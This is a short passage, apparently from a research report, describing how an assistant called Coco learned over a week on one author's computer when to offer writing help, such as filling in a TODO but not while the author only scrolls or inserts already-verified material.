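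The participants' data stayed private, but Shao and colleagues examined the rules that Coco had learned on one author's computer. By the second day, it treated a visible "TODO" as a sign that help might be welcome. By the fifth, it offered help when the author was filling in a TODO, but not when the author was only scrolling through the document to check it. By the seventh, it had learned to help when the author was writing missing text, but not when the author was inserting material that someone had already verified.
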